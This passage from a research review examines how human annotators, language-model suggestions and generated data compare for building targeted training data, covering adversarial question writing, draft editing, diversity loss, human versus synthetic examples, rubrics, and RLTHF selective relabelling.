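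Suggested questions did not reliably save time on their own. In six of the nine settings without suggested answers, people trying to fool the target model were slower than unaided writers, although a larger share of their questions succeeded. When answers were suggested too, people were faster than unaided writers in all six settings, and these were the largest time savings. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that the job then resembles checking more than writing, since a worker can keep asking for suggestions until a good one appears.

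### Whether the data stays as good

To test the quality of the data, the researchers trained a fresh copy of ELECTRA on the 2,000 questions from each setting. They scored its answers with F1, this time applied to words. If the correct answer is "Zdeno Chara" and the model outputs "captain Zdeno Chara", two of its three words are correct, so precision is 2/3. The output includes both words of the correct answer, so recall is 1. This gives an F1 of 0.8, or 80%.

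The table gives F1 scores on five tests. Three consist of questions that people wrote to fool the models BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, listed here from weakest to strongest. The MRQA score is an average over 12 question-answering datasets on varied subjects.

| Setting | SQuAD | BiDAF-based | BERT-based | RoBERTa-based | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing, unaided | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
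| Adversarial writing, unaided | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Suggested questions, SQuAD generator, uncertainty | 86.1 | 51.8 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 58.4 |
| Suggested questions and answers, AdversarialQA generator, likelihood | 83.8 | 49.7 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Suggested questions and answers, AdversarialQA generator, adversarial | 83.9 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The fastest adversarial setting raised the score on the BERT-based test from 34.2 to 40.3, but none of the assisted settings matched unaided adversarial writing on MRQA or the BiDAF-based test. So the claim that suggestions save time without lowering quality is true only for some tests.

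The gains on the harder tests also depended on earlier human work. The generator had been trained on AdversarialQA, the source of the three adversarial tests. With a generator trained only on SQuAD, the BERT-based scores were between 27.7 and 31.1, all below the 34.2 achieved without suggestions. The suggestions seem to have passed on what earlier annotators had discovered about fooling models, so a developer without such a collection would probably gain less from them.

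The results were more favourable to the assisted settings when the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set. Unaided adversarial writing then scored 60.1 on MRQA and 53.2 on the BiDAF-based test, while the best assisted settings scored 61.0 and 55.4. This is arguably the fairer comparison, since developers usually mix targeted data with ordinary examples. However, it matches the best of many assisted settings against a single unaided one, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

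A high error rate was a poor guide to the value of the data. When people wrote ordinary questions with adversarially selected suggestions, 4.02% of the questions fooled the target model, compared with 1.86% for unaided adversarial writing, yet training on them gave a score of only 54.3 on MRQA. Only about 37 of the 2,000 questions from unaided adversarial writing fooled the model, which is unlikely to explain its lead of almost 7 points over ordinary writing. Trying to fool a model probably changes how people write all their questions, including the ones that fail to fool it.

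Workers in the experiment looked for any question that would fool the target model, rather than starting from a known failure mode, and the researchers then trained a new model on the results. The experiment is good evidence on how suggestions affect writing, but only indirect evidence on whether they help people write data to fix a particular failure.

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) gives more reason to distinguish between trying to fool a model and succeeding. The study randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to write questions that might fool BERT, questions that might fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. None of the workers had suggestions from a model. They all saw the same pool of passages and received the same basic pay, with a bonus for each question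 that fooled the model. The study took seven months and produced over 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, using only the passages on which somebody had fooled BERT. The first set contained the questions that had fooled BERT, the second contained a random sample of all the questions people had written while trying to fool it, and the third contained questions written without a model. Each passage contributed the same number of questions to all three sets.

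The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, calculated from the published scores. The adversarial tests are the three that Bartolo and colleagues used.

| Training questions | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, MRQA | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
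| Written without a model | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa considerably on adversarial tests. On MRQA, however, ordinary questions gave the best average for both BERT and RoBERTa, and BERT did significantly better with them on 9 of the 12 datasets. Most of the loss came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. RoBERTa's MRQA average was 5.9 points below the result with ordinary questions when the training set contained only these successful attempts, and 1.3 points below when it included failed ones. Adding the original training data reduced this gap to 0.7. A team that pays people to search for failures should therefore train on their valid failed attempts too.

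The bonus also affected what people asked about. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably better at dates and people, so workers learned to avoid them. Training only on questions that fooled BERT gives a model less practice with these common types.

Kaushik and colleagues disagree with Bartolo and colleagues about MRQA, where Bartolo's team found that unaided adversarial questions beat ordinary ones by almost 7 points. Bartolo's team had kept the failed attempts, which may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that adversarial data helps most when there is little data.

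Another experiment found the opposite pattern over time. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues had people write statements that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. Over 20 rounds, they collected 11,000 statements from each of three groups. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set was about 1,000 statements that experts wrote without trying to fool any model.

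Ordinary writing gave the best results for the first four rounds, or about 2,200 statements. By the end, the model trained on data from the group whose model was regularly updated made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues started with a model that could already do the task, whereas Bartolo and colleagues trained theirs only on the new questions, so the amounts of new data may not be comparable. The result still suggests that adversarial writing is more useful when the model people are attacking is regularly updated.

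### Editing drafts

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that editing existing questions might be cheaper than writing new ones and might keep people from settling into a few types of question. In *SynthBio*, Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) had people edit longer texts, fictional biographies for testing models that turn a list of facts into prose. A language model wrote most of the facts about each invented person, and people corrected them. The model then wrote three biographies from each corrected list, and people corrected those too.

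| Measure | Lists of facts | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 2,793 | 8,304 |
| Drafts beyond saving | 2.3% | 43% |
| Drafts edited | 44% | 55% |
| Average time per draft | 154 seconds | 239 seconds |

Nearly all the biographies people kept needed changes. If the average time includes the rejected drafts, people spent about seven minutes reviewing for each biography kept, plus the time spent on its list of facts. Yuan and colleagues had no group writing biographies from scratch, so their experiment doesn't measure how much time the drafts saved. Writing time varies widely with the task. In *DRInQ* (2026), people took about two minutes on average to invent a conversational setting and a remark with an implied meaning. A draft would save little time on such a task if reading and correcting it took nearly as long.

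The editing produced good data. Reviewers found that the finished biographies mentioned 86% of the listed facts, compared with 44% for an existing dataset taken from Wikipedia. However, the editors left in many of the model's assumptions. Western institutions and awards were too common, and 5.1% of the invented people had doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans. One biography implausibly had a Korean man serving in the US military. Some biographies used inconsistent pronouns, even though the instructions told editors to correct them.

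These errors illustrate anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. An editor can easily spot a date that contradicts the list, but each doctorate looks plausible by itself, so an editor can see that there are too many only by looking at the whole collection. In targeted data, anchoring could leave a hidden pattern in every example, which the target model could learn as a shortcut. Someone therefore has to inspect the finished dataset as well as the individual drafts.

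People may also mostly label the model's examples and hardly edit them. In *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 wrote pairs of sentences, and crowd workers labelled each pair and could revise it. Only 3.54% of the pairs in the final dataset contained a revision. That figure understates how often people made changes, because the researchers kept a revision only if both of the pair's reviewers had made one. They also asked for minimal edits because they feared that too much freedom would bring back the repetitive patterns common in crowd workers' own writing.

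### Whether suggestions narrow what people write

If many annotators use the same generator, their examples may become more alike. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, measured this in 300 short essays on ten topics by 38 experienced writers. In each session, a writer produced three essays in random order: one unaided, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from a version of InstructGPT, tuned on human feedback. Some writers did several sessions. Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, and they accepted one about 70% of the time.

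The researchers reduced each essay to its main points and measured how much essays on the same topic overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for unaided essays, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant, and it was small. Each model contributed about a third of the text in its essays, so the amount of help doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

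The text that people typed themselves was as varied as before, but InstructGPT kept contributing similar text. This suggests that a model tuned to please users may be a poor source of varied suggestions for a team collecting training data.

Newer models produce the same effect, but payment can reduce it. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomized experiments with GPT-5 mini. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote product pitches. Half of each group could use the model. Independently of model access, half could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality.

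People who used the model wrote texts that were more alike than those of people who worked unaided, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of 28 comparisons. The model's first complete drafts were far more alike than the final texts, because people edited them or asked for changes. Many of its stories began with "I woke up". In the product pitches, people paid for originality produced more varied text than those paid for quality on six of seven measures. The results for stories mostly pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. Even with the bonus for originality, assisted texts were less varied than unaided ones, and their technical quality was somewhat lower.

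The bonus for originality seems to have worked mainly by getting people to copy less. Those who kept little of the model's wording wrote stories about as varied as those of unaided writers. But they chose how much to copy, so they may have been more original to begin with. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more. Assisted writers saved little time, averaging 18.6 minutes per story compared with 20.6 for unaided writers.

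These experiments involved creative writing, which can go in almost any direction. Annotators have less freedom, but they can still fall back on familiar wording from their material. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) compared exam questions for an operating systems course and found that those written with a model's help were closer to the textbook than the instructor's own questions were. In targeted data, a question that repeats its source too closely may miss the different ways users would phrase it.

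Anchoring also occurs in labelling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers anchored on a model's suggested labels, although the researchers think experts might resist more. Scepticism about AI may help, since *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that annotators with a less favourable attitude to AI corrected a model's labels more accurately because they left fewer of its errors in place.

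Suggestions can also make people's examples more varied if unaided writers tend to choose safe ones. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) tested this with 12 Adobe employees, who wrote pairs of database queries and matching questions in plain English. Each person worked for five minutes by hand, five with ChatGPT and five with a purpose-built tool called SQLsynth, in random order.

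| Method | Pairs in five minutes | Correct pairs | Variety of tables used |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2.00 | 65.6% | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT | 3.75 | 72.9% | 0.81 |
| SQLsynth | 8.75 | 95.6% | 0.83 |

The last column measures how much the pairs varied in the number of database tables they used, where a higher figure means more variety. People writing by hand mostly wrote simple queries and rarely combined tables. ChatGPT produced more complicated queries, which people often accepted without changes even though more than a quarter of the resulting pairs were wrong.

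SQLsynth gets its variety by building random valid queries from a set of grammar rules. A language model translates each query into a question, and the software highlights any part of either one that has no counterpart in the other, so the person can see where to edit. The developer can change the probabilities in the rules to produce more queries of a particular kind, which would suit targeted data.

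Database queries suit this method unusually well because software can generate them from rules and run them to check for errors. The participants had also watched a tutorial on SQLsynth and practised with it beforehand. The researchers compared the pairs people wrote but did not train a model on them. Still, SQLsynth shows how a developer can control the variety of suggestions without relying on a language model's tendencies or each annotator's imagination.

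## Whether human-written examples add what generated ones lack

A person writing with a model's suggestions still costs far more than the model alone. The third premise in the case for a hybrid pipeline is that, for this extra cost, the person adds something generated data lacks. Testing this premise requires people and a model to write data for the same gap, and developers to retrain the target model on each set. The CRAFT and EvalTree experiments don't make this comparison, because a model wrote all the training examples in both.

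Supporters of human authorship make three main arguments. People know what the finished model is supposed to do, while a generator has to infer it. Some people also have more expertise in the subject than the generator. And people make different mistakes from the generator, so training on their examples doesn't pass the generator's faults on to the new model. However, a model can write as many examples as a developer wants, it applies the same instructions to all of them, and as of 2026 it often writes better than a crowd worker.

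### People and GPT-3.5 on the same errors

The most direct comparison comes from *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025), a study of "unknown unknowns", which are errors a classifier makes with high confidence. The threshold for high confidence was 65%, which is not very high when there are only two possible answers and a guess scores 50%.

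The classifiers, BERT and Llama 2 7B, did three tasks: deciding whether two sentences mean the same (the MRPC dataset), whether a film review is positive (IMDB), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). To collect enough errors, the researchers used two programs that alter a text until the classifier changes its mind. TextFooler swaps words for near-synonyms, and DeepWordBug misspells them. The repair then went as follows:

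1. The author, either a person or GPT-3.5 Turbo, compares an original text with the altered version and writes down a likely cause of the error. One cause might be that the classifier is thrown by uncommon words such as "dejected".
2. An author of the same kind reads that explanation and proposes a different cause, in the hope of reaching errors nobody has found yet.
3. Working from one of these explanations, an author writes a new example and labels it.
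4. The researchers add the new examples to the original training data, retrain the classifier and attack it again on separate test texts.

The new examples made up 2% of each training set, or 73 for MRPC, 500 for IMDB and 2,095 for QNLI. The researchers recruited the 168 human authors through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. As a control, they corrected the labels of errors they had already found and trained on those instead.

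The table shows the drop in the number of high-confidence errors, calculated from the published counts. Each figure for a task is an average over the two classifiers and the two attack programs.

| Task | Corrected labels only | Examples by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Examples by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (MRPC) | 6.2% | 27.7% | 43.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8.1% | 23.8% | 18.7% |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 9.6% | 18.8% | 2.6% |
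| All three | 8.0% | 23.4% | 21.7% |

Human-written and GPT-3.5-written examples both beat the control on average, and accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within about a percentage point of the original. Lippmann and colleagues conclude that people do well on familiar tasks. This fits the results on MRPC and QNLI but not on IMDB, where GPT-3.5 did better even though judging whether a film review is favourable is a very familiar task.

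The advantage of human examples on MRPC also depends heavily on one result. When TextFooler attacked BERT, human examples cut the errors by 56% and generated ones by 11%. Across the other eleven combinations, the average reduction was 19% for human examples and 25% for generated ones. The published counts don't include a measure of variation between training runs, and results from a set of 73 examples could owe a lot to chance.

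The result on QNLI is easier to explain, because several participants had not understood the task. They were making an honest effort, so their examples passed the checks for careless answers, and in one case the retrained classifier made 5% more errors than before. But people also had insights that the model missed. One participant realised that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference. Human authors therefore varied more than GPT-3.5, in both directions, which suggests that selecting and training them matters more than hiring many of them.

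The human part of the study cost $1,072, at $12 an hour, and the model's part cost $46. Crowd workers produced about the same average repair at 23 times the price. However, the errors came from programs that tamper with text, so the study provides little evidence about mistakes that depend on what users want.

In a smaller trial in the same paper, the researchers created blind spots in a classifier by removing film reviews with certain positive or negative words from its training data. They then described each gap, and a model wrote new examples from their descriptions. High-confidence errors fell by 74% to 81%, compared with 31% for a classifier that had reviews removed at random and 55% for one that had none removed. The researchers already knew what was wrong because they had caused it, so the trial measures how much an accurate description helps, not how easily people can produce one.

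### Taking the human examples away

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced human-written training examples with generated ones in steps until no human examples were left, keeping the total number fixed, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture. Four of their eight datasets were for fact verification, where a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and four were for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted with three human examples, generated each replacement from the same source text as the example it replaced.

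The table gives results for the question-answering datasets. The scores measure how closely the wording of an answer matches that of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns come from a separate experiment with 5,000 training examples and are averages of three runs.

| Dataset | All human | 90% generated | All generated | 5,000, all generated | 5,000, including 125 human |
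|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 38.4 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 | 36.9 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 35.2 | 37.4 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 69.5 |

Replacing the first 90% of the human examples with generated ones lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and the score on ROPES rose. Replacing the last 10% lowered scores by between 4.6 and 26.3 points. Putting back 125 human examples raised the score in all 12 runs. The pattern also appeared in fact verification, in three other languages, and with GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator. With 1,000 examples in total, 25 of them human, the benefit usually appeared but was much less stable. This matters here because targeted datasets are often that small or smaller.

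The human examples may mainly teach a model the conventions of the test, such as how long an answer should be, since 125 examples are unlikely to teach it much about reading. Generated answers tended to be longer than human ones. On CoQA, removing the last human examples cut exact matches from 36.2% to 13.6%, but a looser measure, based on whether one answer contains the other, stayed at 58.2%. Many of the answers that lost marks were probably right but too long. This can't be the whole explanation, because the looser measure fell on ROPES and QAConv.

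In a further experiment, Ashok and May trained models on some fact-verification datasets and tested them on a different one. Moving from all-human to all-generated training data lowered accuracy by between 5.6 and 7.4 points. The decline was steady, with no sudden drop when the last human examples were replaced. The human data therefore had some general value, but the last few human examples had an outsized effect only when the test data came from the same source.

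### How many generated examples equal 200 human ones

Ashok and May also estimated an exchange rate. They trained models on generated datasets of various sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = a + b × log(number of examples)

The researchers then added 200 human examples to a generated dataset and used the curve of score against the amount of generated data to find how many generated examples would have produced the same score. Each doubling of the data adds the same number of points on such a curve. If a doubling adds one point, then human examples that add five points improve the score as much as multiplying the generated data by 32.

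| Dataset | Extra generated examples needed, mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 |
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 |

Small errors in the score become huge errors in these numbers, and Ashok and May advise against taking the largest ones literally. On FEVER, the model had nearly stopped improving with either kind of data. On WANLI, the average implies that a human example is better value if it costs less than about 88 times as much as a generated one.

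GPT-3 wrote WANLI's sentence pairs, though, and people mostly just labelled them, so the value of the 200 "human" examples can't have come from human prose. It may have come from the labels, or from the filtering that removed weak pairs.

Lippmann's team added a small amount of new data to a human-made training set and found generated examples as good as human ones. Ashok and May found that a model does badly when they removed the human data and trained it only on generated examples. These results are compatible because Lippmann's team kept the original human data. Repairing a failure mode usually resembles that case, so people may not need to write the new examples if the original data already contains human examples of the right kind.

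### Knowing what counts as a good answer

Neither study was a hard test of the argument about specification, because the correct answers were mostly clear. They are less clear for a chat model's failures, where somebody has to decide whether the model should answer a question, ask for more information or refuse. An author who decides wrongly will write fluent examples of the wrong behaviour.

Rubrics, the lists of marking criteria that CRAFT uses, offer a way to test this because they put the specification in writing. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote criteria for 1,147 requests without seeing any answers. Each request came with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. Model judges then chose between the answers with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, or with the human ones. GPT-5.1's choices matched people's preferences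 51.5% of the time without criteria, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human criteria. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 57.3%, 60.4% and 82.5%. Across seven judges, agreement was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human criteria than with the judges' own.

Using more computation to sample extra lists of generated criteria left Gemini 3 Flash at about 57%, while just two human-written criteria per request brought it to 75.4%.

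Two examples show what the models missed when they wrote criteria. One user wanted code to translate every possible query from one database language to another. The human criteria required the answer to say this was unrealistic and specify which queries it covered. The generated criteria required a particular software library, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria rewarded asking for the rate, while the generated ones rewarded correct arithmetic with an invented rate. A generator that missed the same problem would write training data that teaches the target model to invent rates.

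Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose requests on which length, formatting or confident tone favoured the worse answer, so the gap on everyday requests is probably smaller. Human criteria also had an advantage because people supplied the preferences too. Even so, the gap is large, and it has not closed since. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, had GPT-5.1 draft criteria, test them on sample answers and revise them. Their method beat all the automatic alternatives they tried, but its rankings of answers correlated with rankings based on experts' criteria at only 0.43 on average. They recommend that experts review the results. Their employer, Handshake AI, supplies expert-made data, so it has an interest in that advice.

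Sometimes the generated standard is reasonable but isn't the one the developer needs. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a study of marking short answers, includes a biology test whose human-written rubric is based on the number of scientific questions a pupil raises. The generated rubric rewarded depth of understanding instead. That is the wrong standard for predicting the marks teachers gave under the original rubric, even if many teachers might prefer it.

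### One set of instructions or many examples

This evidence doesn't show that a person has to write every example. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote general principles for judging financial research and screened a bank of 200 typical tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the criteria for each new question and looked up the expected figures, and Claude Opus 5 checked every criterion. The finished criteria tracked expert scoring as closely as those of the best competing generator, and analysts at the company that built the system preferred them in a blind review. Those analysts were hardly neutral, but the experiment used much newer models than *RubricBench* did and gave the models access to evidence.

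*Writer-R1* (2026) compared generated and human-curated criteria for revising open-ended writing. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.864 when it revised its work with generated criteria and 0.838 with human-curated ones, but another model did better with the human criteria. A model did the scoring, so the result may partly reflect preferences the models share.

The specification argument is therefore strongest for the first few decisions about a failure mode. Once people have decided that the target model should ask for a missing interest rate, a current model can probably write the next hundred examples.

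### Expert knowledge

*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that generated criteria for medical answers captured the general intent but missed detailed points grounded in clinical practice. Showing the generator human-written criteria for similar questions made its own criteria closer to the human-written ones, so an expert's work on one case can help with others.

Experts are not necessarily the best people to write the answers, however. HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, includes answers written by people and criteria written by physicians. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human answers did not score highly under those criteria, so they gave them to their generator as ordinary examples rather than as answers to imitate. A busy physician may know what a complete answer needs and still leave some of it out. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts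 criticise a model's answers instead of writing their own, and a model turns the criticism into rubrics and better answers.

### Mistakes of a different kind

If the generator and the target model share a weakness, the generator may fail to produce the examples that would expose it. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, looked for signs of this in reading tests about negation and quantities. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two tests that crowd workers had written. Sixteen researchers and doctoral students judged that the generated versions followed the guidelines better in five of six comparisons, mostly by small margins.

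The generated tests were also easier for most models. GPT-4o answered 69.8% of the human-written negation questions correctly and 84.1% of the generated ones. On quantities, o3-mini scored 74.3 on the human-written questions and 90.9 on the generated ones. Llama 3.3 70B was a partial exception, since it scored lower on some of the generated negation tests than on the human-written ones. People wrote longer questions and interpreted the guidelines more freely. Reviewers marked them down for this, but it may have made their questions less predictable.

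These were test questions, and the experiments with adversarial writing showed that harder questions don't always make better training data. The finding is more immediately useful for retesting. A developer who checks a repair for negation with only generated questions could easily conclude that it worked when the model would still get questions phrased by a person wrong.

*So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compares training data for a model that makes rude messages polite. Models trained on rude text written by Llama 3 and Qwen3 all scored lower overall than one trained on human data, which scored 0.481, and the largest gap was 0.159. The human data contained 390 different insults, while Qwen3 used a single swear word more than 15,000 times. The generated text here lacked the variety of real abuse, and the models trained on it encountered insults that were not in their training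 data.

*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) offers a plausible reason for such repetition. A model that starts each batch with no memory of the last keeps returning to its most probable outputs, while a crowd's writing varies because its members differ. Developers can supply some of the variety themselves. Ashok and May gave their generator a different source text each time, and its fact-verification claims contained fewer duplicates than the human-written ones. The generated claims still made worse training data, so a low duplicate count does not guarantee good data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that drawing on several generators, which is cheaper than hiring writers, reduced the loss of variety in the models trained on their output.

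### Volume and skill

The argument from volume is strong when examples are interchangeable. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) found that generated preference pairs matched or beat human ones at every budget where it tested both. The argument is weaker for targeted data, because ProbeLLM's repairs stopped improving after about 200 examples, and a developer may be able to afford to have people write that many.

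Two recent papers suggest that models can learn to write skilfully from human-written books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared models with writers who had postgraduate degrees in creative writing, and readers preferred the output of models trained on an author's books. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also attributes expert-level writing to fine-tuning on high-quality books. In both cases, the models learned the skill from human authors but could then write new passages without them.

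In scientific writing, human-written examples may have something that generated ones lack. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an automated search for grading criteria found some that scored human-written sections of papers above sections by Muse Spark 1.1, a 2026 model. The gap was wider when the human paper was better written. Because the search was looking for criteria that separate the two, the result shows that they differ but not that the difference would matter in training.

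Literary quality is also a poor predictor of whether an example repairs a fault. The two studies that retrained models on comparable human and generated data across several tasks used GPT-3.5 Turbo as their main generator and crowd workers or existing datasets for the human data. None of the newer studies had experts and a 2026 model write training data for the same failure mode. That experiment would need only a few hundred examples from each, plus a third set that the model writes from the experts' description.

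## People correct only the labels a model is likely to get wrong

Some repairs need only corrected labels, not new examples, as with the contradictory question pairs in the Quora dataset. Checking a whole dataset by hand is expensive. It is cheaper to have a model label everything and have people check only the labels that are probably wrong.

*ACT as Human* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model, the labeller, labels every example. A second program, the selector, scores how likely each label is to be correct, and people relabel some of the examples based on those scores. These methods differ mainly in how the selector works.

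People in this arrangement can correct labels on inputs the developer already has, but they can't supply a missing kind of input. If every question in a dataset includes all the necessary figures, correcting its labels won't teach the target model to ask for a missing interest rate. With preference pairs, the annotator can also only choose between the two answers supplied. If both answers contain harmful suggestions, an example given in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), neither label makes the pair good training data.

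### Ranking labels by how well they fit

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, apply this division of labour to preference pairs. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. They used two public datasets: HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training pairs of chatbot replies compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, with 93,000 training examples based on summaries of Reddit posts. The method works in rounds:

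1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task, the criteria for a good answer and both answers in a pair, and chooses one. It does this for every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on GPT-4o's choices.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The reward difference is the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected.
4. Software ranks the pairs from the largest difference to the smallest and decides which labels to keep, which to reverse and which to send to people.
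5. The researchers train a new reward model on the improved labels, and the software ranks all the pairs again.

The ranking helps identify likely labeling errors because a reward model learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If GPT-4o usually prefers the more accurate summary but occasionally picks the less accurate one, the reward model will still tend to score the more accurate summary higher in those few pairs, even though it trained on GPT-4o's mistakes. The reward differences for those pairs, measured in the direction of GPT-4o's labels, will therefore be small or negative.

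The ranked differences, plotted from left to right, fall steeply, level off and then fall steeply again. The elbow is the bend where the first steep fall ends, and the labels to its left are mostly correct. The knee is the bend where the second fall begins, and the labels to its right are much less accurate. The software estimates both points from the slope of the curve.

The reflection point has the same reward difference as the elbow but with the opposite sign. If the elbow is at +2, the reflection point is at −2. Reversing a label reverses the sign of its reward difference, so a pair at −2.6 would move to +2.6, among the trusted pairs. The software therefore reverses all labels beyond the reflection point without human review. People start at the reflection point and work back towards the knee until the round's budget runs out.

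Here is an invented example with six pairs. The third column converts each difference into a probability with the reward-model formula given earlier.

| Pair | Reward difference | Probability that GPT-4o chose the better answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 98% | Label kept and used in the next round |
| B (elbow) | 2.0 | 88% | Label kept and used in the next round |
| C | 1.4 | 80% | Label kept and used in the next round |
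| D (knee) | 0.7 | 67% | Label kept but left out of the next round's training |
| E | −0.9 | 29% | A person decides |
| F | −2.6 | 7% | Label reversed without review |

Two settings control what the next reward model learns from. The back-off ratio determines how far short of the knee the selection stops, which is why D is left out. A large ratio gives cleaner but less varied training data, so Xu and colleagues started at 60% and reduced it to 10% in later rounds. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human-labelled pair appears in the training data. They set it to four so that thousands of GPT-4o labels would not outweigh a few human corrections.

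If the person reverses E's label, the next reward model trains on A, B and C once each and on E four times. It may then give D a negative difference, in which case D could go to a person in the second round.

### Agreement with 6 to 7% of the human labels

Xu and colleagues got the best results by running these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then using the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset. Each round used human labels for 4% of the quarter, or 1% of the full dataset.

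On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs (about 9,700) raised agreement with the reference labels on separate test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the pairs (about 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. New reward models trained on the fully relabelled datasets reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues consider these results comparable to those from having people label everything.

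They also compared the method with labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Per human label, RLTHF improved agreement 15.9 times as much on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right pairs, as a further experiment shows. That experiment started from the labels of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, and ran for five rounds.

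| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no back-off or amplification | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Sending the suspicious pairs to people achieved almost nothing without back-off and amplification. The random baseline seems to have used neither setting, so some of RLTHF's advantage over it may come from how it used the corrections in training. A fairer test would apply both settings to randomly chosen labels too.

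### Where the human labels came from

No annotators took part in the experiments. When RLTHF called for a human label, the software looked it up in the existing dataset. Before the experiments, the researchers had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct in every experiment.

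Xu and colleagues explain that the original datasets contain many annotator mistakes, which end up among the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. The concern is reasonable, but the solution favours RLTHF, because a quarter of the "human" labels in HH-RLHF are really a reward model's choices, which should be easier for another reward model to learn than the originals. Agreement with actual annotators would probably be lower than 91.8%.

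The 6 to 7% also leaves out much of the cost. Altering the labels required all the human labels, which a developer using RLTHF to save money wouldn't have. Annotators who see mostly difficult pairs may work more slowly and disagree more often than those who see a random selection, and amplification repeats each of their mistakes four times. Every round also requires training another reward model while the annotators wait, so Xu and colleagues recommend dividing the work into a few large batches, although doing it all at once lowered agreement by up to 4.2 percentage points.

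They then used the relabelled data to train a 3-billion-parameter chat model with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair without using a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the chat model's answers to 4,000 test prompts before and after this training. The table shows how often Claude preferred the answers given after training.

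| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
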